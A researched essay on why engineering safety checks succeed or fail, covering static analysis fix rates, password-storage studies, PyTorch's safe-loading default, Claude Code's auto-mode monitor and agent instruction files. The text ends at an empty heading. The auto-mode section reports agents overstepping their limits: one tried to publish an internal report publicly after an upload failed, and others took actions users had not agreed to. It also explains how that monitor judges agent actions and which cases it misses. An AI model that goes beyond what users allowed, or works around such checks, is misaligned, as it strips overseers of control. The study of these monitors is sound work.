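At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team went through the list of issues by hand and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. Developers acted on almost none of the reports, even though the team had worked hard on accuracy and estimated that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

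The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for code review and to post its findings as comments on that change. The fix rate, the share of reported issues that developers resolve, rose above 70%, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers. A developer who gets a report about old code has to put aside the current problem and work out what the old code does. During a review, the developer already has the changed code in mind and expects comments on it. It is also clearer who should act on a warning during review, because the person who made the change is usually responsible for it, while whoever wrote a faulty line years ago may have left the company.

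Two technical choices helped. Infer reported only issues that the change had introduced, and it could recognise an old issue even if someone had moved the code to another file. It also analysed only the code it needed to check the change, which took about 15 to 20 minutes. A full run could take more than an hour, and by then a reviewer might already have approved the change.

### Other explanations for the difference

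Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between Infer's two fix rates. If developers had had a 70% chance of fixing each issue on the nightly list, they would have fixed two or fewer out of 20 less than one time in a million. But Facebook did not assign issues to the two methods at random, and the two sets of issues probably differed.

The nightly list covered code that was already in use. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers rated 74% of the issues Google's tools flagged during compilation as "real problems", but only 21% of those in code already added to the shared codebase. (Compilation turns source code into a program a computer can run.) Tests and reviewers have usually caught the worst faults by then. Some of the issues on Infer's nightly list may therefore have mattered less than those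 it found in new changes.

Fixing old code can also break something that works. Engineers face social pressure during a review, too. Google notes in a chapter on static analysis that reviewers push authors to deal with warnings. The jump from almost zero to 70% therefore combines the effects of timing, newer faults and a colleague who can see the warning. A cleaner test would use only new warnings and show the same authors a random half during the review and the other half the next morning.

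Google's experience with FindBugs, a program that looks for faults in Java code, shows that warnings can fail even when they appear during code review. In 2006, the company put the program's findings on a dashboard that few engineers visited. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings but fixed only 640 of the 3,954 they reviewed, or 16%. Google then posted FindBugs warnings during code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. Google's developers lost confidence in the warnings because of false alarms, and individual settings meant that colleagues saw different warnings on the same code. Google dropped the system when it replaced its review tool in 2011.

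Fix rates also depend on the type of fault. Infer's warnings about concurrency errors had a fix rate of only about 50% during review. These errors occur when two parts of a program interfere with each other by using the same data at once. Developers still valued the warnings because such errors are hard to track down by other means.

### Security warnings and the specialist on call

Zoncolan, another Facebook program, checks more than 100 million lines of code, most of it behind the company's website, for security and privacy faults. It traces data that an outsider controls to places in the code where the data could do damage. In one example, a form for adding someone to a group built a web address from a member number that the user supplied. An attacker could supply part of another address instead, so that submitting the form would delete the user's account.

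What happens to a finding depends on how reliable it is and where the fault lies:

- For the types of fault it detects most reliably, Zoncolan comments directly on the proposed change.
- Less certain findings about a change go to the security engineer on call, who checks them, blocks the change if necessary and helps the author fix it.
- Findings in existing code go on a list for security engineers, who pass the real ones to product teams.

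Facebook reported that about 80% of Zoncolan's findings led to action, though for existing code a security engineer's request to a product team could count as action even without a fix. Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or outsiders who reported bugs for a reward. Over six months, it caught 211 severe bugs in new changes and 122 in existing code. Facebook also knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed, and there could be others that nobody had found.

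Zoncolan's list of existing faults was useful even though Infer's nightly list had failed. Security engineers went through Zoncolan's list as part of their job, while Infer's list interrupted developers who were busy with something else. A company with enough specialists could likewise have them check uncertain AI-safety warnings.

### Why engineers dismiss correct warnings

Sadowski and colleagues call a warning an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. By this definition, a correct warning that a developer doesn't understand is a false positive, while a mistaken one that leads to clearer code is not. Google requires every check it shows during code review to meet four criteria:

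- Any engineer can understand the warning.
- It is easy to act on and explains how to fix the problem.
- Fewer than 10% of its reports are effective false positives.
- It could improve the code significantly.

Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it has worked well at Google. The company is stricter about checks that run during compilation, because a failed check stops the engineer's work. Those checks must have no effective false positives and concern correctness rather than style. Google avoids compilation warnings that engineers can ignore, because it found that engineers ignored them.

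Reviewers and authors can click "Not useful" on a warning, and reviewers can also click "Please fix". If too many of the clicks on a check are "Not useful", Google turns the check off until its developers improve it. Sometimes better wording is enough. One check flagged calls that gave a text-formatting function too many values. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong, but in every case the developer had used a type of placeholder that the function didn't accept. The complaints stopped once the warning included this explanation.

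In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the team behind OpenAI's automated code reviewer expresses a similar idea as a formula for the value of a comment:

*chance it is correct × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a bug found in review saves an hour of later work, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. A comment about a missing full stop might be right 95% of the time but save only one minute, so the engineer would lose about four and a half minutes on average.

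The formula is harder to apply to safety warnings, because the harm may fall on someone else. If an engineer ignores a warning and the bank wrongly refuses an older applicant, the applicant can lose a great deal while the engineer loses nothing. Engineers who count only their own time may not think even a perfectly accurate warning is worth acting on. A low action rate can mean that a safety warning is poor or that engineers have little reason to care, and under Google's rule the company would turn the warning off in either case.

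### AutoCommenter and Google's written rules

Google has hundreds of pages of coding advice for some programming languages, and much of it is too vague for a linter to check. A linter can detect whether a function has an explanatory comment, but not whether the comment is clear. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, which uses a language model to apply this advice.

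Google trained AutoCommenter's model partly on about 800,000 examples from past reviews in which a person commented on code and linked to a rule. When it receives a file, the model outputs the location of a possible problem, a link to the rule and a confidence score. AutoCommenter discards results with low scores and those on lines the author hasn't changed. It then posts a comment with a short summary of the rule and the link.

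About 3,000 volunteers began using it in July 2022. Some soon complained about its comments on importing code in Python. Google had changed that rule earlier in the year, but the model had learned the old version from past reviews. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team blocked the outdated comments. A company that revised its safety policy would have the same problem with any automated reviewer trained on old comments.

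After several months, only 54% of the comments that received feedback had positive feedback. Fifteen developers then rated about 370 of these comments, and the unhelpful ones followed clear patterns:

- The linked page covered several rules, so the author couldn't tell which one applied.
- The rule was contentious or had exceptions that the model hadn't learned.
- The model consistently misapplied the rule.
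- The comment was correct but trivial, such as one about a missing full stop.

Google suppressed 17 rules that the raters' answers had identified, and five similar ones. Removing the 17 alone would have raised the share of positive feedback from 54% to 66%. After the team also rewrote the summaries of frequently cited rules, the share reached the target of 80%. Part of the gain came from removing the least popular comments, which raises the average without improving the others.

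To estimate how many comments code authors resolved, Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared 6,000 files at the time of a comment with their final versions. The model no longer made the comment on half of the final versions. The researchers checked 40 of those cases by hand and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80%, so authors resolved about 40% of comments overall. Because the hand-checked sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 46%.

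Google also ran a randomised experiment in July 2023, giving AutoCommenter to about half of its developers. The tool had no significant effect on the length of reviews, the time developers actively spent on them or the number of rounds they took. Developers with AutoCommenter wrote code slightly faster. These results suggest that such comments need not slow a team down, but they don't show whether the comments improve its code.

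### AI reviewers in 2025 and 2026

*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a later system, Uber's AI reviewer, which uses separate prompts to look for bugs and security flaws as well as breaches of the company's coding rules. It examines more than 90% of Uber's code changes. Another prompt grades each comment, and the system then merges duplicates and drops the kinds of comment that engineers have rated poorly, such as those about style. The median wait for results is four minutes.

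Engineers mark as useful 75% of the uReview comments they rate, and Uber estimates that code authors address 65% of all its comments. Uber runs uReview five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if none of the runs repeats it. The 65% may be too high, because Google's hand check found that one in five comments that disappeared had done so without being addressed. Uber compares the 65% with 51% for human reviewers' comments, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 51% comes from internal audits and counts only comments that the code author considered to be about a bug and fixed.

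OpenAI's automated reviewer checks every change the company's engineers propose. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The share was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for those written by people. The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to avoid false alarms, since engineers stop using a noisy tool. The team also warns that engineers may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Letting the reviewer miss more bugs increases this risk, because more faulty code passes without comment.

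*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI comments in 341 open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. A ready-made fix was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment. They seldom explained why they left one unresolved, replying to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. The researchers read 470 of these discussions. In 112, the developer said the code was meant to be that way, and in 67 the AI was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved.

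The rates in the table look comparable, but each study counted something different.

| Tool | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| **Infer**, during review | Over 70% | Developers resolved the reported issue |
| **Zoncolan** | About 80% | The author removed the problem, or a specialist took it up |
| **AutoCommenter**, Vijayvergiya and colleagues | About 40% | The comment no longer applied, with a correction based on 40 hand-checked cases |
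| **uReview**, Roy Choudhary and colleagues | 65% | Five more runs did not repeat the comment |
| **OpenAI's reviewer**, Trębacz and colleagues | 52.7% | The author changed the code in response |
| **Copilot** in open-source projects, Cynthia and colleagues | 72.9% | Someone marked the discussion as resolved |

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that closing a review discussion doesn't prove the fault is fixed. In one example, a reviewer notices that a program accepts −3 as a quantity, which should be positive. The programmer blocks negative numbers, so the program now rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A later change can also bring a fault back after the discussion is closed. At the bank, an engineer could respond to a warning about older applicants by testing everyone over 60 as one group, and miss a much higher error rate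 among people over 80.

Written rules may also have less influence than their number suggests. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) tracked 464 rules that the Japanese company GA technologies had extracted from its reviewers' past comments. An AI reviewer used the rules to check developers' changes before human review. Over 65 days, it cited 259 of them at least once, and only 94, or 20.3% of all the rules, led to a recorded code change. The records don't show whether the 205 uncited rules never applied or the AI reviewer overlooked them.

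Even a citation was weak evidence that a rule had an effect. Asada and colleagues read 79 comments citing 12 of the rules, and 45 asked for no change. To tell whether its safety rules have an effect, a company that gives them to an AI reviewer or puts them in coding agents' instruction files would therefore need to count the changes each rule leads to.

### What linters find in machine-learning code

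Some linters look for problems specific to machine learning, including ones that make safety tests misleading. One such problem is data leakage, in which information from the test data influences the model's training. This makes the test too easy, like an exam whose questions the students have already seen.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) show in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* how much leakage can inflate a model's test score. Using a dataset of random values, they chose which columns to keep based on all the data, then set some aside for testing. The model they trained scored 76%, when it should have been right about half the time.

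The program traces data through the code and looks for leakage, meaning steps that mix information from training and test cases. It was 92.9% accurate, usually took a few seconds, and found leakage in nearly 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks. Those notebooks included tutorials and competition entries, so the rate in commercial products may differ.

*LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) brings this kind of check into VS Code, a popular code editor, and can rewrite the faulty code. The user has to click a button to start the check, so, like Google's dashboard, it depends on engineers remembering to use it.

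Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, built a tool that checks code for nine poor practices in the use of language models. They found at least one in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects. One of the nine is failing to specify a model version, which means the supplier might replace the version a team tested with one it hasn't. About 9% of the tool's warnings were wrong, and it missed 28% of the problems. Even if developers acted on every correct warning, which is unlikely, the 9% rate would only just meet Google's 10% limit.

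In *Automatic Identification of Machine Learning-Specific Code Smells*, Hamfelt and Rocha (2025) ran their linter, MLpylint, on 160 open-source applications and surveyed 15 professionals about it. They concluded that it was useful and planned to study how to fit it into developers' normal work, the step that made Infer effective. General-purpose linters are a poor substitute for ones designed for machine learning. In *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects*, van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2021) ran Pylint, a general-purpose linter, on 74 projects. It found a lot of duplicated code but could not reliably check whether developers were using the machine-learning library PyTorch correctly.

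### Which safety requirements a program can check

A program can check a requirement if meeting or breaking it leaves a clear trace in the code or files, as a missing evaluation does. Google can already block a change that lacks test files, and another of its checks warns when a Chrome experiment lacks the necessary approvals. The bank could similarly block any new model that lacks a group error report for that exact version.

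Unsafe file formats are also easy to detect. Developers often save models in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden commands when someone opens the file. A linter can flag every line that loads such a file and suggest a safer format.

| Requirement | What a program can check | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluate every new model** | Whether a report exists for this version | Whether the evaluation measures the right harms |
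| **Keep test data out of training** | Whether the code mixes the two | Whether a column gives away the answer in a way that only its meaning reveals |
| **Load model files safely** | Whether the format can run commands | Whether to trust the supplier |
| **Compare error rates across groups** | Whether the gap is within the limit | Which groups to compare and what gap is acceptable |
| **Use the model fairly** | Whether the team has recorded a decision | Whether the use is fair |

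Fairness depends on facts the code doesn't contain. Two banks could run identical code to predict which customers will struggle with repayments. One might offer those customers more time to pay, while the other tries to sell them expensive loans. An AI reviewer could generate a question about the code's purpose if it had a description of the product, but Roy Choudhary and colleagues found that uReview could not properly assess a system's design from code alone. A general comment about fairness would also resemble the ones Google's raters disliked, because the subject is broad and contentious and seldom has an obvious fix.

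Engineers are more likely to act on a narrower warning. When an engineer at the bank proposes deleting the age column, a program could post the comment, "The group error report needs this column. Keep a copy for testing." The engineer can understand this immediately and fix the problem in a minute or two, though someone else still has to decide whether the bank should use the model.

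## Default settings for password storage and coding-agent permissions

Unlike a warning, which an engineer can dismiss, a default setting takes effect even when the engineer does nothing. How much a safe default adds depends on what engineers would do without one. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn measured this for password storage.

### Who stored the passwords securely

A website should store a hash of each user's password, a scrambled version that is very hard to turn back into the original. If it stores passwords as plain text, anyone who gets hold of the database can read them. The code should add a salt to each password before hashing it, a random string that gives two users with the same password different hashes.

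In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to finish the registration feature of a university social network. The web pages and database already existed, and the students had to write the code that saved a new user's details. They could look up anything online.

The researchers told half the students that the study was about password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that it was about the usability of certain Java frameworks, which are ready-made code for building applications. Half of each group used Spring, which includes a helper that hashes and salts passwords. The others used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which has no such helper, so they had to write the code themselves or find a library.

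*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Many who had left passwords unprotected said they would have been more careful for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers, for €100 or €200 each, to do a similar job in JSF (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). The table leaves out one freelancer who suspected that the job was a study.

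| Developers | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Students using JSF**, no helper | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Students using Spring**, with a helper | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Freelancers using JSF**, first submission | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

Asking made a large difference in both samples, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. But any hash counts as secure in the table, including outdated ones. Of the 13 freelancers who hashed the passwords when asked, only five reached six points, the level of good industry practice, on the researchers' seven-point scale. Another five scored one point.

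In a further test, described in *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020), 36 company developers did significantly better than the students, but asking for secure storage still had a significant effect, and so did the framework. The company developers knew they were in a study, as Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) note in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*. That may not matter much, because when the team repeated the freelancer study and told the freelancers they were in a study, it found no significant change in behaviour.

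### Asking, helping and doing it by default

Spring's helper made no difference unless students had been asked for security. In the first study, all five Spring students who had not been asked stored the passwords as plain text, even though they understood hashing well enough to explain it afterwards. In the larger study, eight of the 20 students who had not been asked did not know that hashing and salting mattered. Others had put a working product first or thought security was not part of the task.

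Once someone had asked, the helper mainly improved the quality of the result. The seven successful Spring students all scored six points, while the five successful JSF students scored between two and six. This difference could be due to chance because so few students succeeded. One Spring student scored six but could not explain hashing or salting correctly. A good helper can make up for missing knowledge, but developers have to know they have a reason to look for one.

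Eight of the 20 students did not produce a secure solution even when directly asked for one. Six of the eight never attempted it and blamed technical difficulties, and three of those six had not got the registration feature working either. They spent their fixed time on the part that anyone testing the page would notice, and an engineer with a release due has the same incentive.

The freelancers treated security as extra work that cost more. At €100, 12 of 18 accepted the job when the description did not mention security, but only 11 of 31 did when it asked for secure storage. One freelancer wanted another €20 to add it. Another offered, "If you want, I can store the encrypted password," although the instructions already required secure storage.

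Asking for secure storage after the code was submitted also worked fairly well. The researchers told 18 freelancers that their code stored passwords as plain text and asked them to store the passwords securely. Twelve then added a hash, and a typical revision took about three hours. The request was specific, concerned code the freelancer had just written, and came from the person who was paying.

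Asking developers to plan for security is less effective. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that prompting developers to write a specification before they coded had only a small positive effect on password storage. It concludes that lists of what developers must do "are not working".

The obvious remedy is a framework that stores passwords securely unless a developer turns the protection off. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for one and found none. They suggest it would be hard for a framework to stop developers from saving passwords in plain text, because a database stores a password like any other string. These experiments therefore show how little protection developers add when nobody asks for it, but they did not test how well a secure default would work.

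The experiments suggest that a helpful code library would do little to get teams to compare the bank's error rates if they have never thought of doing so, and that asking them to would work for perhaps half to two thirds. A testing tool could make the comparison by default because, unlike a database, it can detect when someone scores a model, though it would still need the age column.

### Password storage with AI assistants

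AI assistants could have changed these results, since an assistant can write the hashing code in seconds. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 80 freelancers in four groups of 20. They returned any submission that left the passwords in effect unprotected and asked for a secure version. The number they had to return depended heavily on the original instructions:

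- With no extra instruction, they returned 15 of 20.
- With an instruction to use an AI assistant, they returned 17.
- With an instruction to store passwords securely, they returned three.
- With both instructions, they returned six.

The instruction to use AI did not replace the instruction about security. In a smaller study with 21 students, ChatGPT mentioned a suitable hashing method while answering one student's question about something else. The student copied the other suggestions into the program but left that one out.

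The freelancers did the work in the first half of 2024, with assistants much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer assistant might well hash passwords without being asked, which would supply the default that the frameworks lacked. Whether it did would depend more on the company that built the assistant than on the engineer using it.

### PyTorch's safer default for loading models

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has changed its default for loading saved models. For years, its loading function could run commands hidden in pickle files unless the engineer chose otherwise. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, the function by default loads only plain arrays of numbers and a few other simple types, which is enough to load the weights, the numbers a model has learned. Someone at the bank who downloads a model from a stranger gets this protection without having read any guidance on file formats.

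The change broke working code. PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that files with only plain weights should load as before, but files with a whole model object would fail. Files with certain other contents, such as NumPy arrays, would fail until an engineer added those types to an approved list. PyTorch had been warning users about the change since version 2.4.

An engineer whose model no longer loads can easily undo the protection. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user had approved one type and the file still wouldn't load. The first fix listed in the error message was to restore the old setting, with a warning to do so only for a file from a trusted source. Someone with an hour until a release will probably find that quicker than working out which types to approve.

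Software packagers took this approach with torchsnapshot, another program that loads PyTorch files. *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* changes one line to restore the old setting. This may be safe enough if people load only files they saved themselves, but anyone who installs that package gets the old behaviour, whatever PyTorch's default is.

The new default is still an improvement for teams that override it, because they must write the unsafe choice explicitly in their code, where a linter can flag it and a colleague can question it. Previously, code that omitted the setting was unsafe, and reviewers had nothing to notice. PyTorch has not reported how many projects switched back, so the reduction in risk is unknown.

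### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code's original default relied on the user's attention. Before running a command or modifying a file, the agent prompted the user to approve that one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of prompts at the time. By August 2026, they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

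Anthropic estimates that developers can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take an engineer an hour and 40 minutes. Approving them all immediately would take a few minutes, and doing so almost never causes harm.

For that reason, the 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts concern a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A person who approves 97% rejects 30, and those 30 might include all of the dangerous commands or none of them.

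How people changed their settings is better evidence of what they thought of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

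Some of these users may have had good reason to skip the prompts, since an agent can do little damage in a sandbox, an isolated environment. But Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain, and it is unlikely that a quarter of all sessions ran in one.

### The planted command

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated check on the same commands.

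| | Testers | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous commands stopped** | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| **Stopped by this method only** | 6 | 800 |
| **Early in a session** | About 17% stopped | About the same throughout |
| **After 50 or more prompts** | About 5% stopped | About the same throughout |

Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little here. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

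The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval becoming a habit. It could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve without reading get through prompts faster. Anthropic does not explain how the research company chose when the planted command would appear. Choosing the time at random for each tester would have made the comparison more reliable.

The testers were also not working on their own code. Engineers who know a project may see at once that a command doesn't belong there, and they have something to lose if it runs, so they would probably do better than the testers. But they would have to do much better to change the conclusion. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would stop only about 41%, less than half the automated rate. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being studied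 (the Hawthorne effect), which may have raised their catch rate and offset some of this difference.

The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, the kind the automated check is meant to stop. Its lead could be smaller for commands that are harmful only in a particular project. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can leave agents running longer when nobody has to approve each step.

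### How auto mode replaces the prompts

Anthropic calls the setting that uses this check "auto mode". It deals with an agent's actions in three ways:

- The agent can read and search files without any check.
- It can edit files inside the project, because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets someone review or undo the change.
- Almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model that allows or blocks it.

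This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't affect the decision. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, does not authorise the agent to delete branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a server that colleagues share, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

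The check has two stages. A quick first pass blocks any doubtful action, and in Anthropic's tests it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second pass rechecks only the blocked actions. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but the second pass also allows some dangerous actions that the first had blocked.

Even if the check wrongly blocks only 0.4% of safe actions, many of its blocks could be false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare too. If five in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, the check would correctly block about four and wrongly block about four, so half of its blocks would be false alarms. That is far above the 10% that Google tolerates for warnings during code review. But a false alarm from Google's tools takes up an engineer's time, whereas a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue without involving anyone.

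Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. In an automated run with nobody to ask, it stops the process. A user who has seen no prompts for hours may read the next one more carefully, especially after a series of blocks, but Anthropic has not published a test of this. The fallback doesn't help when the check wrongly allows an action, because only blocked actions count towards the limits.

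Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It stayed optional at first for large organisations and for people who use Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

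The new default does not reach everyone who would benefit. Users who had already chosen another setting might see a single message suggesting the switch, and nothing changed for those who had fixed their default. Many people who had bypassed the checks probably belong to one of these groups. They have the most to gain because they have no protection, but they can keep bypassing the checks. While auto mode is on, however, it suspends broad rules that users wrote for themselves.

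Anthropic acknowledges in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The tester study suggests that such people are uncommon, but a company might have a few working on its most sensitive systems, and it would do well to keep prompts switched on for them.

### Harm in real sessions and missed actions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored seven out of ten for severity.

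Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action that scored seven or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every level of severity. Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects with real consequences.

It is weaker in other ways. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not mean that 6.3% of all sessions with manual approval caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it caused just as much harm. Auto mode was also still optional in May and June, and the people who chose it may have worked on different projects or given clearer instructions. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions in each group. The result fits the tester study, but it cannot show by itself that auto mode reduces harm.

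The check also misses real cases. In Anthropic's test, it allowed 17% of 52 actions from the company's own employees' sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

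Anthropic has since improved the check with help from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. On Apollo's artificial test cases, the share of missed actions fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the check more information about the project it protects. Those cases differ from everyday work, so the 7% is not an updated version of the 17% figure.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

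Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans for whole tasks. It doesn't explain the gap, part of which probably has nothing to do with safety. An engineer may reject a plan because they prefer another design or forgot to mention a requirement. Plans often need changes, whereas most commands are routine steps in work the engineer has already requested.

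Plans are also easier to judge than commands. The agent presents a plan before it starts, while the engineer is still thinking about what the task should achieve, and one plan covers many later steps. Sending it back delays the task by a few minutes. A command comes up mid-task, often while the engineer is busy with something else, and refusing it may hold up work that is nearly finished. Timing seems to have made a similar difference to Infer's warnings at Facebook.

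The content of an approval request matters too. Suppose an agent at the bank asks for permission to run a script called "clean_data". The prompt shows the script's name but not that it deletes the age column. If the agent's plan included "remove unused columns, including age", the engineer could object. Auto mode would probably not catch the problem, because the agent can edit a script inside the project without a check, and the check focuses on actions that are destructive or reach outside the project. A rule in the agent's instruction file could help, if the agent followed it.

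A plan can't cover what an agent will do when something unexpected happens. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. No sensible plan would have included that step, and auto mode blocked it. A team that reviews plans still needs something to check the agent's actions.

Anthropic's figures don't show whether people notice danger in a plan more often than in a command. An experiment could place the same harmful step in a plan for half the participants and in an approval prompt for the rest. It could also vary the number of plans each person sees, because engineers approving 50 plans a day might soon approve those by habit as well.

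## Written safety rules for AI coding agents

When a coding agent writes the code, it needs the safety guidance while working, and the engineer needs the guidance to review the result and keep the rules up to date. If the bank's rule about comparing error rates exists only in a policy document, the agent won't have it unless someone adds it to the agent's input, usually through an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

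*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub in October 2026. It found at least one of these two files in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 projects with the most stars.

### How an instruction file reaches the agent

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) explains that most agent software finds the instruction file when a session starts and adds its text to the prompt, where it stays until the session ends. The model receives the rules together with the engineer's request, the code it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. Claude Code also reads instruction files in subfolders when its work reaches them. Until September 2026, it ignored AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md imported it.

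Written safety rules are text that the model takes into account. A rule against deleting customer data works the same way as a rule about indentation, and neither can stop a command from running.

The two readers may also react differently to the same rule. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. One file banned a library that the project's code imported in 107 places. A new colleague who noticed this would probably ask whether the team was phasing the library out, but an agent has only the one sentence banning the library to weigh against 107 examples of its use.

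### What the files contain and how they grow

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 projects and sorted the contents of 332 by hand. Only 14.8% of the 332 covered security, compared with 75.9% for testing. None of the study's 16 categories was about fairness or harm to users, so it can't show how many files contain a rule like the bank's.

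*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 files written for Cursor, an AI code editor, and analysed a sample of 65 rule files by hand. About 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. This doesn't conflict with the 14.8%, which is a share of files rather than instructions. Most of the Cursor projects were small and had one maintainer, who may have had little to protect. Some of the security content was too vague to act on, such as "Security best practices are followed".

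Zarzycki found at least one prohibition in 77.8% of projects with instruction files, but 74.0% of all instructions came without a reason. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that missing reasons make old rules hard to remove. An engineer can add a rule in a minute, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it was meant to prevent, and the person who knew may have left.

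Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost when someone rewrote most of a file at once. The file then began to grow again. Such a rewrite could easily remove a safety rule whose purpose nobody remembers.

Chakrabarti also tested a remedy, using artificial writing tasks in which one AI model maintained the instructions for another. Without comments explaining why each instruction was there, the instructions grew to about three times the size they needed to be. With comments, they stayed within 1.4% of the needed size and worked equally well. The bank could add the comment "the group error report needs it" beside its rule about keeping the age column.

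Dos Santos and colleagues checked the agent instruction files of 100 popular projects for six common mistakes and flagged 91 of them for at least one, though some of these were false alarms. They confirmed by hand that 58 files repeated rules a linter could enforce, 29 included instructions for rare tasks and 16 contained contradictions. Forty-two files were at least 200 lines long, and 24 had never changed since they were created. The researchers took their list of mistakes from published advice and did not test whether any of them made agents less likely to follow instructions.

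### How often agents follow a written rule

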